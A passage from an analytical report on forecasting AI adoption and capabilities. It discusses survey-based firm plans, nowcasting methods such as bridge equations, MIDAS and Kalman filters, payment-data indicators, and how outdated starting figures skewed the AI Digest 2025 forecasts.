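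Both curves are also far off for 2021, because adoption hardly moved between 2021 and 2023 and then grew quickly, a pattern that a single logistic curve can't reproduce. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that one curve with a fixed ceiling will put the ceiling too low, since each new wave of technology creates uses that didn't exist before. It proposes adding together three logistic curves, one for older machine learning, one for generative AI and agents, and one for more autonomous systems. In principle, this matches the EU figures better. But three curves have nine constants, more than twice the number of survey results, and the forecaster has to guess the size of a wave that has hardly begun.

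Other attempts have had similar trouble. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fitted a logistic curve to nine yearly figures, for 2017 to 2025, from McKinsey's survey of companies. The fitted speed was 0.25, but the curve explained only 70% of the variation, and the paper acknowledges that adoption did not follow a clean S-curve. Its forecasts for AI agents instead use a speed of 0.85, because agents are said to be spreading faster than AI in general. The ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that will adopt later doubles every 2.8 years at a speed of 0.25 and every 10 months at 0.85. The forecast therefore depends mostly on a speed that was not estimated from the adoption data.

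The same paper fitted a curve to the share of US job advertisements that mention AI, using 373 weekly averages from 2019 to 2026. The curve's midpoint falls in 2030, so all of these observations come from its first half and, despite their number, are not much help in estimating its ceiling.

Use can also fall. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) followed an AI document-analysis tool available to 1,200 staff at one large company over 18 months. Weekly users dipped, then recovered as the company built the tool into its normal software and later let it automate tasks. A curve that allowed for a dip fit the data with less than a quarter of the error of either the logistic or the Bass curve, but a better fit to past data may not mean better forecasts. The study also covers only one tool at one company, and dips at different firms would partly cancel out in a national figure.

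### Asking firms about their plans

Firms may know things about their future that past figures don't show, such as a contract they are about to sign. BTOS asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they think they will be using it during the next six months. The share answering yes to the second question can serve as a forecast, which can be checked against the share that report using AI in the same survey six months later.

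In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper published in July 2026, Highfill and Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use from 2023 to 2026. They found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. On average, firms predicted their use to within 2 percentage points, according to the Bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, although accuracy varied greatly between industries.

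The comparison covers totals, not individual firms. If one firm abandons its plan to adopt AI and another adopts it without having planned to, the total can still be correct.

TechInformed, a technology news site, reports two of the paper's comparisons. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

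The Census Bureau's own early results for 2023 show larger changes than those in TechInformed. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and 6.3% expected to be using it within six months. By the end of February 2024, 5.4% were using it. In both sources, actual growth was at most about two thirds of what firms had expected.

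### Plans against a forecast of no change

An error of 2 percentage points is more than half the 2023 adoption rate, which was below 4%. The simplest way to judge firms' plans is to compare them with a forecast of no change in adoption. The table does this for three periods, using figures from Bonney and colleagues, the September 2024 level of about 5.7% implied by Allen, and later figures from TechInformed.

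| Date of plans | Use at the time | Planned use | Actual use about six months later | Miss by plans | Miss by no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | 6.3% | 5.4% | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Late 2025 | About 18% | Over 20% | Just over 21% | About 1 point | About 3 points |

Firms' stated plans were more accurate than a no-change forecast in two of the three periods, but less accurate in February 2024. Adoption rose by only 1.7 and 0.3 points in the two early periods, so a method that missed by 2 points would have been worse than assuming no change. A 2-point miss is less serious when adoption is around 20% and rising by 3 points in half a year.

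A forecast that continues the recent trend is harder for firms' stated plans to beat. In February 2024, continuing the pace of the previous five months would have predicted adoption of about 7.4% six months later, which was 1.7 points too high and less accurate than the plans. In late 2025, continuing the older question's pace of 3.9 points a year for six months gives about 20%, which is off by about 1 point, the same as the plans.

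How accurate firms' plans look for 2026 also depends on the date of the check. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms were using AI and 22% expected to be within six months, based on the BTOS supplement from November 2025 to January 2026. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts actual use at 19.8% on 3 May 2026. Compared with that figure, the plans were about 2 points too high and a forecast of no change was about 2 points too low. The plans look more accurate when compared with the average for the whole quarter.

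The best argument for using firms' stated plans is that they may show a change in the pace of adoption before it happens. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organization, shifted each planned figure forward by six months and compared it with actual use. In August 2024, the share of firms planning to use AI began to climb while actual use stayed on its old trend. Actual use began rising faster at the start of 2025. Around that time, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and Allen notes that adoption was in line with this by the end of June. Use had been about 5.7% the previous September, so a no-change forecast made in early 2025 could have been as much as 3 points too low. Neither that forecast nor one that extended the existing trend could have predicted the faster growth. However, this is a single turning point, and Goldschlag identified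 it afterward. A forecaster in August 2024 would have had to decide whether a few higher readings were the start of a faster rise or just noise.

### Have firms learned to predict better?

Highfill and Samuels call the pattern a learning curve, in which firms gradually get better at judging what they can do with AI, but say a longer series is needed to confirm it. The same pattern could appear without learning if firms always expected moderate growth. Their plans would then be too high while adoption was slow, too low when it sped up, and about right once its pace happened to match their expectations. In the table, the actual rise was about two thirds of the planned rise in the first period, a quarter of it in the second and about one and a half times as large in the third. These ratios vary too much for a forecaster to correct the plans by a fixed factor.

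The wider wording that BTOS adopted in November 2025 makes learning harder to test. Comparing plans from before the change with results from after it would make firms appear to have underestimated their own use by about 7 points, almost entirely because the wording changed. Plans from roughly May to November 2025 therefore have no valid outcome to compare them with. Comparisons under the new wording could begin only in May 2026, so the evidence from late 2025 rests on very few surveys, which were also the first in which firms saw the new question.

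Firms' forecasts missed by much more in individual industries than in the national totals. In the early BTOS data, 6.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, and the industry expected a rise of 3.3 points, to about 10%, within six months. Allen's growth figures for finance imply that only about 7.3% were using it in September 2024. Over the following year, the share more than doubled to 16.6%. By late 2025 the industry was underestimating growth instead. TechInformed reports that finance and professional services both expected their use to grow less by the second quarter of 2026 than it did.

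The same miss is also proportionally larger in industries with lower adoption. In the early data, AI use was 1.4% in construction and 18.1% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. A 2-point miss is more than construction's adoption rate but about a ninth of the information sector's. Some of the variation is noise, since Goldschlag puts the standard errors for single industries at 1 to 3 points.

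### Why plans miss

The BTOS question about planned use covers any time in the next six months, but the question about actual use covers only two weeks. A firm that tries a chatbot in the second month and drops it in the fourth has predicted correctly, yet it counts as a non-user when the six months are up. This mismatch makes planned use somewhat higher than measured use even if every firm predicts its own use correctly.

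Enough firms stop using AI after trying it to affect adoption forecasts. In the early BTOS data, 14.5% of the firms using AI did not expect to be using it in six months, and another 17.6% didn't know. Bonney and colleagues suggest that firms may abandon experiments that fail to bring the expected benefits. The change in the national adoption rate is the small difference between the shares of firms starting and stopping, so it is sensitive to both. Across those surveys, about 5% of firms used AI and 6.5% expected to in six months. The 6.5% included firms that were not yet using AI, which made up 2.8% of all firms. If half of these newcomers had failed to start, adoption would have reached only 5.1%, eliminating nearly all the expected growth.

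Firms can also start and stop using AI at little expense. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 financial executives near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Firms with fewer than 500 workers typically expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026. Subscriptions, services and training made up most AI spending at firms of all sizes. A company that orders a machine has usually committed itself for years, but a software subscription may last a month. A plan to use AI is therefore weaker evidence of what a firm will do than a plan to build a factory.

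In the early data, 22.9% of firms didn't know whether they would be using AI in six months, over three times as many as expected to use it. The planned figure counts all of them as non-users, so if one in twenty had adopted AI, national use would have been more than a percentage point higher than planned. Some of this uncertainty comes from who fills in the form. When the Census Bureau tested the questions, some respondents worked in accounting or finance and were unfamiliar with their company's technical plans. Firms that didn't know whether they were already using AI had 49 employees on average, compared with 19 for firms that said they weren't.

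Staff may also use AI without the respondent's knowledge. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) suggests that "don't know" answers may reflect a gap between employees' informal use and formal adoption by the firm. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but in 23% of firms workers used it for their tasks. Hidden use causes a forecasting error only once the respondent learns of it, because until then it lowers both planned and measured adoption. If the firm then buys licenses for tools its staff already use, measured adoption rises although working habits have hardly changed.

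Finally, the products change within six months. The executives who had not invested in AI often cited immature technology or uncertain capabilities, and a better model could remove that objection before the next survey. A supplier can also add AI to accounting or design software that a firm already has, so the firm starts using AI without deciding to. Bonney and colleagues warn that firms may not report such built-in AI. It is therefore more likely to raise the adoption rate above the planned figure if someone at the firm notices it.

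## Estimating the present from data of different ages

On the decision date, the latest official survey of AI use may be months old, but newer evidence is usually available. Payment companies can count their customers' AI purchases within weeks, and web analytics firms can count visits to AI websites within days. These figures cover different people than the official survey does or measure something else, so a forecaster has to work out what they imply about an official figure that doesn't exist yet.

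The table uses invented numbers to show the problem a forecaster faces on 10 October when estimating the share of firms that used AI in the third quarter.

| Month | Official survey: firms using AI | Payment records: customers paying for AI | Visits to AI websites (April = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 20.0% (whole quarter) | 46% | 100 |
| May | Same quarter | 48% | 103 |
| June | Same quarter | 50% | 107 |
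| July | Missing | 52% | 110 |
| August | Missing | 54% | 112 |
| September | Missing | Missing | 117 |

Deleting every row with a gap would leave a table that ends in June and holds no evidence about the third quarter. Economists have three standard ways of using the incomplete rows, and have tested them mainly on GDP. (In capability data, the Epoch Capabilities Index gets around a similar problem, since most models have results on only some benchmarks.)

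### Bridge equations

A bridge equation predicts the slow series from a fast one. If y is the official share for a quarter and x is the average payment share over the same three months, then

y = α + βx + e,

where e is whatever the payments can't explain. The forecaster first fits α and β to past quarters by ordinary regression. Suppose this gives α = 4 and β = 1/3. The payment figure for September is missing, so the forecaster fills it in with a small auxiliary model, usually one that predicts a series from its own past. Payments have been rising by 2 points a month, which gives 56% for September and an average of 54% for the quarter. The nowcast is 4 + 54/3, or 22%.

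The payment share is more than twice the official share, but α and β absorb the gap as long as it stays constant. A change in the gap distorts the nowcast. For example, if the payment company signs up customers who are unusually keen on AI, and its share rises by 3 points for that reason alone, the nowcast rises by 1 point even though no firm has changed its behavior.

Two unrelated series that both climb steadily will still fit a straight line well when plotted against each other. Most of the nowcasting models that Bańbura and colleagues surveyed therefore use growth rates or changes, which have no such trend.

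### Mixed-frequency regression

Averaging the three months gives July as much influence as September. Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression keeps the months separate and estimates how much each should count:

y = β₀ + β₁[w(1)x₁ + w(2)x₂ + … + w(K)x_K] + e.

Here x₁ is the newest available payment figure, x₂ is the one before it, and so on. Estimating every weight freely would take too much data. In an example from Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006), in *MIDAS Regressions*, a monthly figure that depends on six months of daily data would need 132 weights. They calculate all the weights from two constants instead:

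w(k) = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σⱼ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²), with j running from 1 to K.

The division makes the weights add up to one, so β₁ measures the total effect of the fast series. If θ₁ and θ₂ are both zero, every month counts equally. Other values make the weights fade quickly or slowly, or peak some months back. With θ₁ = −0.69 and θ₂ = 0, each month counts half as much as the one after it. August, July and June then get weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and the weighted payment share is 52.9%, compared with a simple average of 52%.

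This method doesn't require a guess for September, because the forecaster fits the equation to whichever months are available. But the constants depend on how old the newest figure is, so the forecaster has to fit a new equation once September's payments arrive. A MIDAS equation is also limited to a handful of indicators.

### Factor models and the Kalman filter

Central banks follow hundreds of indicators. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, combined about 200 monthly US series in one model, relying on the tendency of economic series to move together. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

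xᵢ(t) = μᵢ + λᵢF(t) + ξᵢ(t)

F(t) = aF(t − 1) + u(t).

F is the common factor, an unobserved number that stands for the state of the economy in month t. Each series i has an average μᵢ, a sensitivity λᵢ to the factor, and movements of its own, ξᵢ. The factor depends on its value a month earlier and a new shock, u. Giannone and colleagues applied the same principle with two factors.

Giannone and colleagues estimated the model in two steps. They first cut the table back to its last complete row and used principal components to estimate the factor and the constants. Then they ran a Kalman smoother on the full table. The smoother is a version of the Kalman filter that also improves the estimates for past months. The filter predicts the factor from its previous value and corrects the prediction with each available figure, giving noisier figures less weight. The researchers assigned every empty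 cell an infinite error variance, which reduces its weight to zero. A final regression, like a bridge equation, converts the factor into GDP growth.

The correction is easiest to follow with a single quantity, such as the share of firms using AI in the invented example. The official figure for the second quarter was 20.0%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. Suppose the forecaster expects a rise of 1.0 point by the third quarter, with a standard error of 1.0. The official figure rolled forward is then 21.0%, with a standard error of

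√(0.3² + 1.0²) = 1.04.

The bridge equation gave a private estimate of 22%. If it has typically missed by 2 points, its standard error is 2. Assuming that the two errors are unrelated, the best weights are proportional to 1 divided by the squared standard error:

weight on the official estimate = (1/1.04²) / (1/1.04² + 1/2²) ≈ 0.79

weight on the private estimate ≈ 0.21

nowcast = 0.79 × 21.0 + 0.21 × 22 ≈ 21.2%.

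The combined standard error is about 0.9, slightly lower than that of the official estimate alone. A Kalman filter calculates the same result as 21.0 + 0.21 × (22 − 21.0). Economists call the difference in brackets the "news", the part of a new figure that the model did not predict. If the private estimate had been exactly 21.0%, the nowcast would not have changed. When the official figure for the third quarter arrives, with its standard error of 0.3, it will get about 90% of the weight.

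In a model with many series, the change in the nowcast is a weighted sum of the news in each release. A forecaster can therefore tell a minister how much each release changed the estimate. Bańbura and colleagues regard this as a major advantage over bridge and MIDAS equations, which don't produce a joint forecast of all the indicators.

### How error shrank for GDP

Giannone and colleagues tested their model on US GDP from 1995 to 2004 against a naive forecast of constant growth. With the data available a week into the second month of a quarter, the model's mean squared error for that quarter was 0.91 times the naive forecast's, which means its root mean squared error was only about 5% lower. Professional forecasters did about as well, with a ratio of 0.94. For the following quarter, both did worse than the naive forecast, with ratios of 1.05 for the model and 1.15 for the forecasters.

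The model's accuracy during the quarter depended on which data had been released. It did worse than the naive forecast throughout the first month, when almost no data about the quarter existed. It beat the naive forecast only after the employment report arrived early in the second month, and its error then kept falling. One of the most useful releases included a business survey from the Philadelphia Fed, which gave the first information about the current month. Industrial production measures output much more directly, but it didn't reduce the error because it came later and mostly repeated what other releases had shown. A rough indicator of AI use could likewise be useful if it arrives months before the survey data on it.

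That test used data as they stood in March 2005, so it did not show how the model performs on data that are later revised. Bańbura and colleagues ran a stricter test for 1995 to 2010, using the data available at the time for most series. Errors again fell as the quarter went on, and the factor model beat the average of 23 bridge equations. Including daily and weekly series made no significant difference. For the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the error variance estimated by the model fell from 0.066 at the start of the quarter to 0.015 by the day of the GDP release, so the standard error roughly halved. Daily data accounted for only 8% of the reduction in variance.

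Even a nowcast's final estimate can be far off. Between late 2011 and late 2022, the final estimates from the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow missed the first official figure for GDP growth by 0.82 percentage points on average. The root mean square error was 1.22 points, so some misses were much larger. A sudden change in the data can also make a model unusable. The New York Fed suspended its factor-model nowcast in September 2021, after the pandemic had caused unprecedented swings in many of the inputs, and relaunched it in 2023 with methods that handle volatile data better (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023, *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*).

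### Payment records

Payment records come closest to an adoption rate among the fast indicators of AI use. Ramp (2026), which supplies companies with payment cards and bill-payment software, counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) has a similar measure for small businesses, based on the bank's business credit cards. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses the bank's account records and instead counts every firm that has ever paid for AI.

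| Source and date | Share | Who could be counted | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, September 2026 | 55.9% | Over 85,000 US businesses on Ramp | A payment for AI that month |
| Chase card data, July 2026 | About 16% | Small businesses with Chase business cards | A card payment for AI that month |
| JPMorganChase, end of 2025 | 17.7% | Small businesses with Chase accounts | Any payment for AI since 2019 |
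| Chase survey, July 2026 | 83% | About 700 small-business owners | The owner reports using AI, including built-in features |
| Census Bureau, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | US firms | The firm reports using AI in the past two weeks |

Business size explains little of the gap between Ramp and Chase, because even among Ramp's small businesses, 50.0% paid for AI. Part of the gap arises because Ramp's data include invoices and bank transfers, while Chase's figure covers only card purchases. The companies' customers also differ. When Ramp (2025) launched the index, it acknowledged as fair the criticism that its customers are more likely than other firms to adopt AI.

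Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes much of the difference between Ramp's adoption rate and the official one to the official survey. A broader survey question did later raise the official rate by about 7 points, but only to about 18%. Weighting firms by employment raises the figure only to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Ramp's rate is therefore a poor estimate of national adoption, though changes in it may still be informative.

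Even changes in Ramp's adoption rate need careful interpretation, because its sample grew from about 30,000 businesses in spring 2025 to over 85,000 in 2026. Medium-sized businesses on Ramp had an adoption rate of 62.5%. Replacing medium-sized businesses with small ones in a tenth of the sample would have lowered the overall rate by 1.25 points, twice the rise from August to September. JPMorganChase's measure still counts a firm as an adopter after it cancels its subscription, so the figure can rise while current use falls.

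All the payment measures miss free tools and most AI features built into other software. The resulting undercount can shrink or grow over time. If a popular free chatbot starts charging, paid adoption will jump without any new users. If an office-software supplier adds a chatbot to its standard package, firms may cancel their separate AI subscriptions and disappear from the count while using AI more.

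### Usage reports, web traffic and revenue

AI companies' usage reports cover only people who use their own products, so they can't give an adoption rate without a separate figure for the population. They are also an uncertain guide to what people do with AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares the Real-Time Population Survey with chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The correlation between the mixes of work tasks in any two of these four sources was below 0.4. Software sorts the chats by their text, usually without knowing the user's job. It put more than 15% of OpenAI's chats under editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task.

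Customers switching between suppliers can make one company's reports misleading within weeks. Ramp tracks spending on tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge for when customers use their models. Between the last week of September and the week ending 23 October 2026, OpenAI's share of this spending fell from 44% to 35%, while Anthropic's rose from 51% to 60%. Adding up the companies' customers doesn't solve the problem, because many firms use both and would be counted twice. In September, 43.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, a total of 84.4%, but only 55.9% paid for any AI. So at least 28.5% paid both, more than half of all AI buyers.

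Web traffic covers anyone who opens a site, including students and people using AI at home, but misses firms that reach the same models through apps or their own software. As people move from websites to apps and agents, visits could fall while AI use grows. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites research in which web searches improved nowcasts of ordinary economic indicators, but searches for a product may track its adoption quite differently from visits to its site.

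Annualized revenue covers paying customers, usually both consumers and companies from many countries. It depends on how much each customer spends as well as how many there are, and spending varies widely. Among businesses on Ramp that paid for AI in September, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,567.53. A few heavy users can therefore raise revenue without any new firm adopting AI.

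New adopters may add little revenue. JPMorganChase found that median monthly spending among small businesses paying for AI fell from about $80 in 2022 to about $30 in 2025, as many firms bought cheap subscriptions for the first time. Spending also understates growth in use when prices fall. In the four weeks to 23 October, token use by businesses in Ramp's token data rose 37.1%, but their spending rose only 8.9%.

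The official surveys that forecasters use to calibrate these indicators can also drift. Allen suggests that companies may at first have been reluctant to admit using AI because of security concerns, while executives now face pressure to report using it. If so, the relationship between survey responses and payment data would change even if the payment data were accurate.

### When the estimates share a bias

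The weights of 0.79 and 0.21 are right only if the two errors are unrelated. Official surveys and payment records both tend to miss firms whose only AI is built into other software. Suppose these are 3% of all firms in the invented example, and both estimates leave them out. The true share is then 24.2%, but the nowcast is still 21.2%, and its 95% interval of roughly 19.4% to 23.0% excludes the true share. A third source with the same gap would narrow the interval without making it more accurate. This bias matters if a ministry wants to know how many firms use AI, but not if it wants to predict the next official figure, which will leave out the same firms.

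Errors can also be correlated without biasing every estimate in the same direction. A bridge equation fitted to the official series can pick up some of that series' errors. If the two errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, combining the estimates with the same weights gives a standard error of 1.1, which is higher than that of the official estimate alone. The best weight on the private estimate falls from 21% to less than 2%.

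A large sample doesn't solve these problems. If Ramp's 85,000 businesses were a random sample, the standard error of its 55.9% would be only 0.17 points. A forecaster who used an error that small for the private estimate, instead of the 2 points by which it had missed, would give it about 97% of the weight. Forecasters have to estimate the standard error by comparing past nowcasts with the official figures that followed.

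### Too little history

Few such comparisons are possible for AI adoption. Economists have developed these methods on GDP for about two decades, but apparently no one has published a nowcast of AI use with a measured error. Giannone and colleagues had data going back to 1982, while the Real-Time Population Survey had asked about generative AI in only eight rounds by May 2026. The MIDAS equation above has four constants to estimate, so fitting it to those eight rounds would leave hardly any data for a test. BTOS publishes much more often, but its current question dates only from November 2025. The Irish ministry has a further difficulty because Ramp and Chase cover American businesses.

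The AI series have also mostly risen, so almost any other growing series would seem to predict AI adoption, including many that would fail when the pace of adoption changed. By contrast, GDP data include booms and recessions, so economists can check whether an indicator turns when GDP does.

A forecaster can still combine two estimates, but has to guess how reliable the private one is. In the invented example, the guess hardly changes the nowcast, which is 21.5% if the private estimate has a standard error of 1 and 21.1% if it has a standard error of 4. If the private estimate were 30% instead of 22%, the same two guesses would give 25.7% and 21.6%.

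## Expert panels, forecasting surveys and outdated starting figures

Organizations often ask panels and survey respondents for forecasts because people can weigh information that is missing from a nowcast's data series, such as a rumored product, a new training technique or a company's spending plans. Most respondents start from a figure that the organizers give them instead of looking up every number themselves. Several forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026 went wrong partly because that figure was old, incomplete or measured differently from the outcome.

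### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Binksmith and colleagues surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter and X posts of AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group expected faster progress than almost anyone else.

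The table gives the median forecast for each benchmark and for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Where it lists two starting figures, the second is the organizers' update after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
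| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The RE-Bench and FrontierMath forecasts were almost exact, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 7 points too high. The OSWorld forecast is harder to judge because the benchmark's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the starting figure and the outcome describe different tests. The forecasts for Cybench and revenue were clearly too low, the first by 20 points and the second by almost half. The errors in Pimpale and colleagues' earlier trend forecasts were nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the survey was much closer on RE-Bench.

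Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, so people were about as uncertain as they should have been. For revenue, only 58% of 111 ranges did, but all of them were for the same outcome, so they are closer to one test than to 111 independent tests.

On two other questions, the errors did not come from an outdated starting figure. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% had been naming computers and technology. The forecasting survey's respondents expected that share to be 2% by the end of 2025, but it was about 0.6%. The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would rate its models a high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many respondents had doubted that models could give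 much help to people without expert training. Epoch AI counts the rating as having happened, although the survey's organizers had said in May 2025 that they would mark the question ambiguous.

### What the old revenue figure cost

The $4.7 billion starting figure is the sum of revenue figures from different dates. Binksmith and colleagues showed respondents $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, an expected $1 billion for Anthropic at the end of the year, and $100 million for xAI in November. Epoch AI later put year-end revenue at about $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, or $6.4 billion together.

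To measure what the old figure cost, assume that respondents chose a growth multiple and applied it to the number they saw. The median forecast then implies growth by a factor of 16/4.7, or 3.40. Actual growth from the year-end figure was 30.4/6.4, or 4.75. The overall miss is the product of two ratios, one for the starting figure and one for growth:

30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.40)

1.90 = 1.36 × 1.40.

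Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

0.642 = 0.309 + 0.333.

On this scale, the outdated starting figure accounts for 48% of the error and the slow assumed growth for 52%. With the right starting figure and the same assumed growth, the forecast would have been $21.8 billion, still $8.6 billion too low.

Epoch AI's own estimate of what respondents would have said is lower, at $19.2 billion. It noticed that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so it multiplied $6.4 billion by three. But tripling the $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, less than the actual median forecast of $16 billion, so the typical respondent must have assumed slightly faster growth or used another method. Replacing that median with Epoch AI's figure removes only 28% of the logarithmic error.

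Some evidence suggests that respondents did multiply the number they saw. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, made the same assumption when discussing the results with Epoch AI. Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion. In a later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described misreading the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, but concluded that the forecast must still have come from multiplying the survey's baseline. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion.

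Other respondents may have based their forecasts on OpenAI's expected revenue of $11.6 billion for all of 2025, which the survey also mentioned. The error in the August figure would not affect those forecasts. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, 22 were too vague for Epoch AI to tell whether they meant annualized or full-year revenue. The 48% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a typical respondent who multiplied the August figure, but it is too high for the group if many did not.

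A respondent who noticed the month next to OpenAI's figure could have corrected nearly all of the error using only the information in the survey question. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by a factor of 2.25 in eight months, from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. At the same rate, it would grow by a factor of √2.25, or 1.5, in the next four months, reaching $5.4 billion in December 2024. The actual figure was about $5.5 billion.

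Respondents could also have estimated growth better by treating the companies separately. Anthropic's revenue had been $100 million in September 2023, so reaching $1 billion by the end of 2024 required 6.3-fold annual growth, much faster than OpenAI's. Continuing both trends to December 2025 gives $18.2 billion for OpenAI and $6.3 billion for Anthropic. With xAI unchanged, the total is nearly $25 billion, which removes about two thirds of the logarithmic error. This method is easier to choose in hindsight, especially as Anthropic's trend was based on only two numbers, one of them a projection.

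### A missed score on Cybench

The survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The organizers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and recorded 45%.

Since scores tend to follow an S-curve, it is better to carry over the expected change in the odds of success than the change in points. The logit of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the natural logarithm of those odds. The median respondent expected a move from 35% to 62%:

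logit(0.62) − logit(0.35) = 0.49 + 0.62 = 1.11.

The same move from 45% gives

logit(0.45) + 1.11 = −0.20 + 1.11 = 0.91,

which is a score of 71%. The miss shrinks from 20 points to 11. The assumption behind this calculation is weaker than it was for revenue, because many of the respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had not extrapolated from any score. They argued that the tasks were hard, or that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores in cybersecurity because these would attract scrutiny. The better starting figure would have done nothing about either belief.

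Respondents also drew very different conclusions from the same starting figure. Cotra overestimated progress on Cybench and nearly every other benchmark in the survey. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the latest estimate for the question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* was 82.6%. That is almost exactly right, but Metaculus forecasters could update their estimates throughout 2025, whereas the survey's respondents had to answer by January.

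### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, and the best reported score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%. About 138 people made forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The project researches AI forecasts and helped run the survey.

Epoch AI puts the median forecast before OpenAI's announcement around 30 points below the outcome, at roughly 11%, and the median afterward around 10 points above it, at roughly 51%. The early median was a forecast for the end of 2025, but it was already too low by the end of 2024. The overall median of 40% was close to the outcome because it pooled one group of forecasts that was far too low with another that was somewhat too high. If the survey had closed a day before the announcement, FrontierMath would have been its worst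 benchmark forecast.

Epoch AI's analyst thinks the later respondents made the analyst's own mistake of reading too much into o3. A difference in measurement may explain most of the overshoot. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's tests determined the outcome, and the highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was about 18.7%. Going from 24% to 51% multiplies the odds of success by about 3.3. Applying the same multiple to the odds at 18.7% gives 43%, about 2 points above the outcome.

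The SWE-bench Verified question had a similar flaw. After the announcement, the organizers raised the starting figure to o3's 71.7%, but o3 had needed up to five attempts at each problem, and the survey's rules allowed only one. The best single-attempt score in December 2024 was 62%. If respondents started from 71.7%, the same growth from 62% would have given about 83%, much closer to the outcome of 80.9%. This estimate is rough because the median forecast includes people who answered before the change, when the starting figure was 55%.

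The table repeats the calculation for all four questions. It keeps the growth that respondents expected and changes only the starting figure.

| Question | Figure shown | Better starting figure | Median forecast | Forecast with the better figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $21.8 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
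| FrontierMath, after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | About 51% | 43% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |

All four forecasts improve with the replacement figures, but these are the questions where someone later found a problem with the starting figure, and a better figure may not always help. Respondents could not have known two of the replacements in time, because Epoch AI calculated the year-end revenue total later and could not test o3 until OpenAI gave outsiders access to it. The replaced SWE-bench and FrontierMath figures were also the newest in the survey. The organizers had updated them within weeks of the news, but both updated numbers measured something slightly different from what the question asked about.

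### A result published before the survey closed

In spring 2026 an expert panel started from a figure that was the latest available when the survey opened but went out of date before it closed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and members of the public about the future of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the round held from 20 April to 11 May. In one question, participants forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026.

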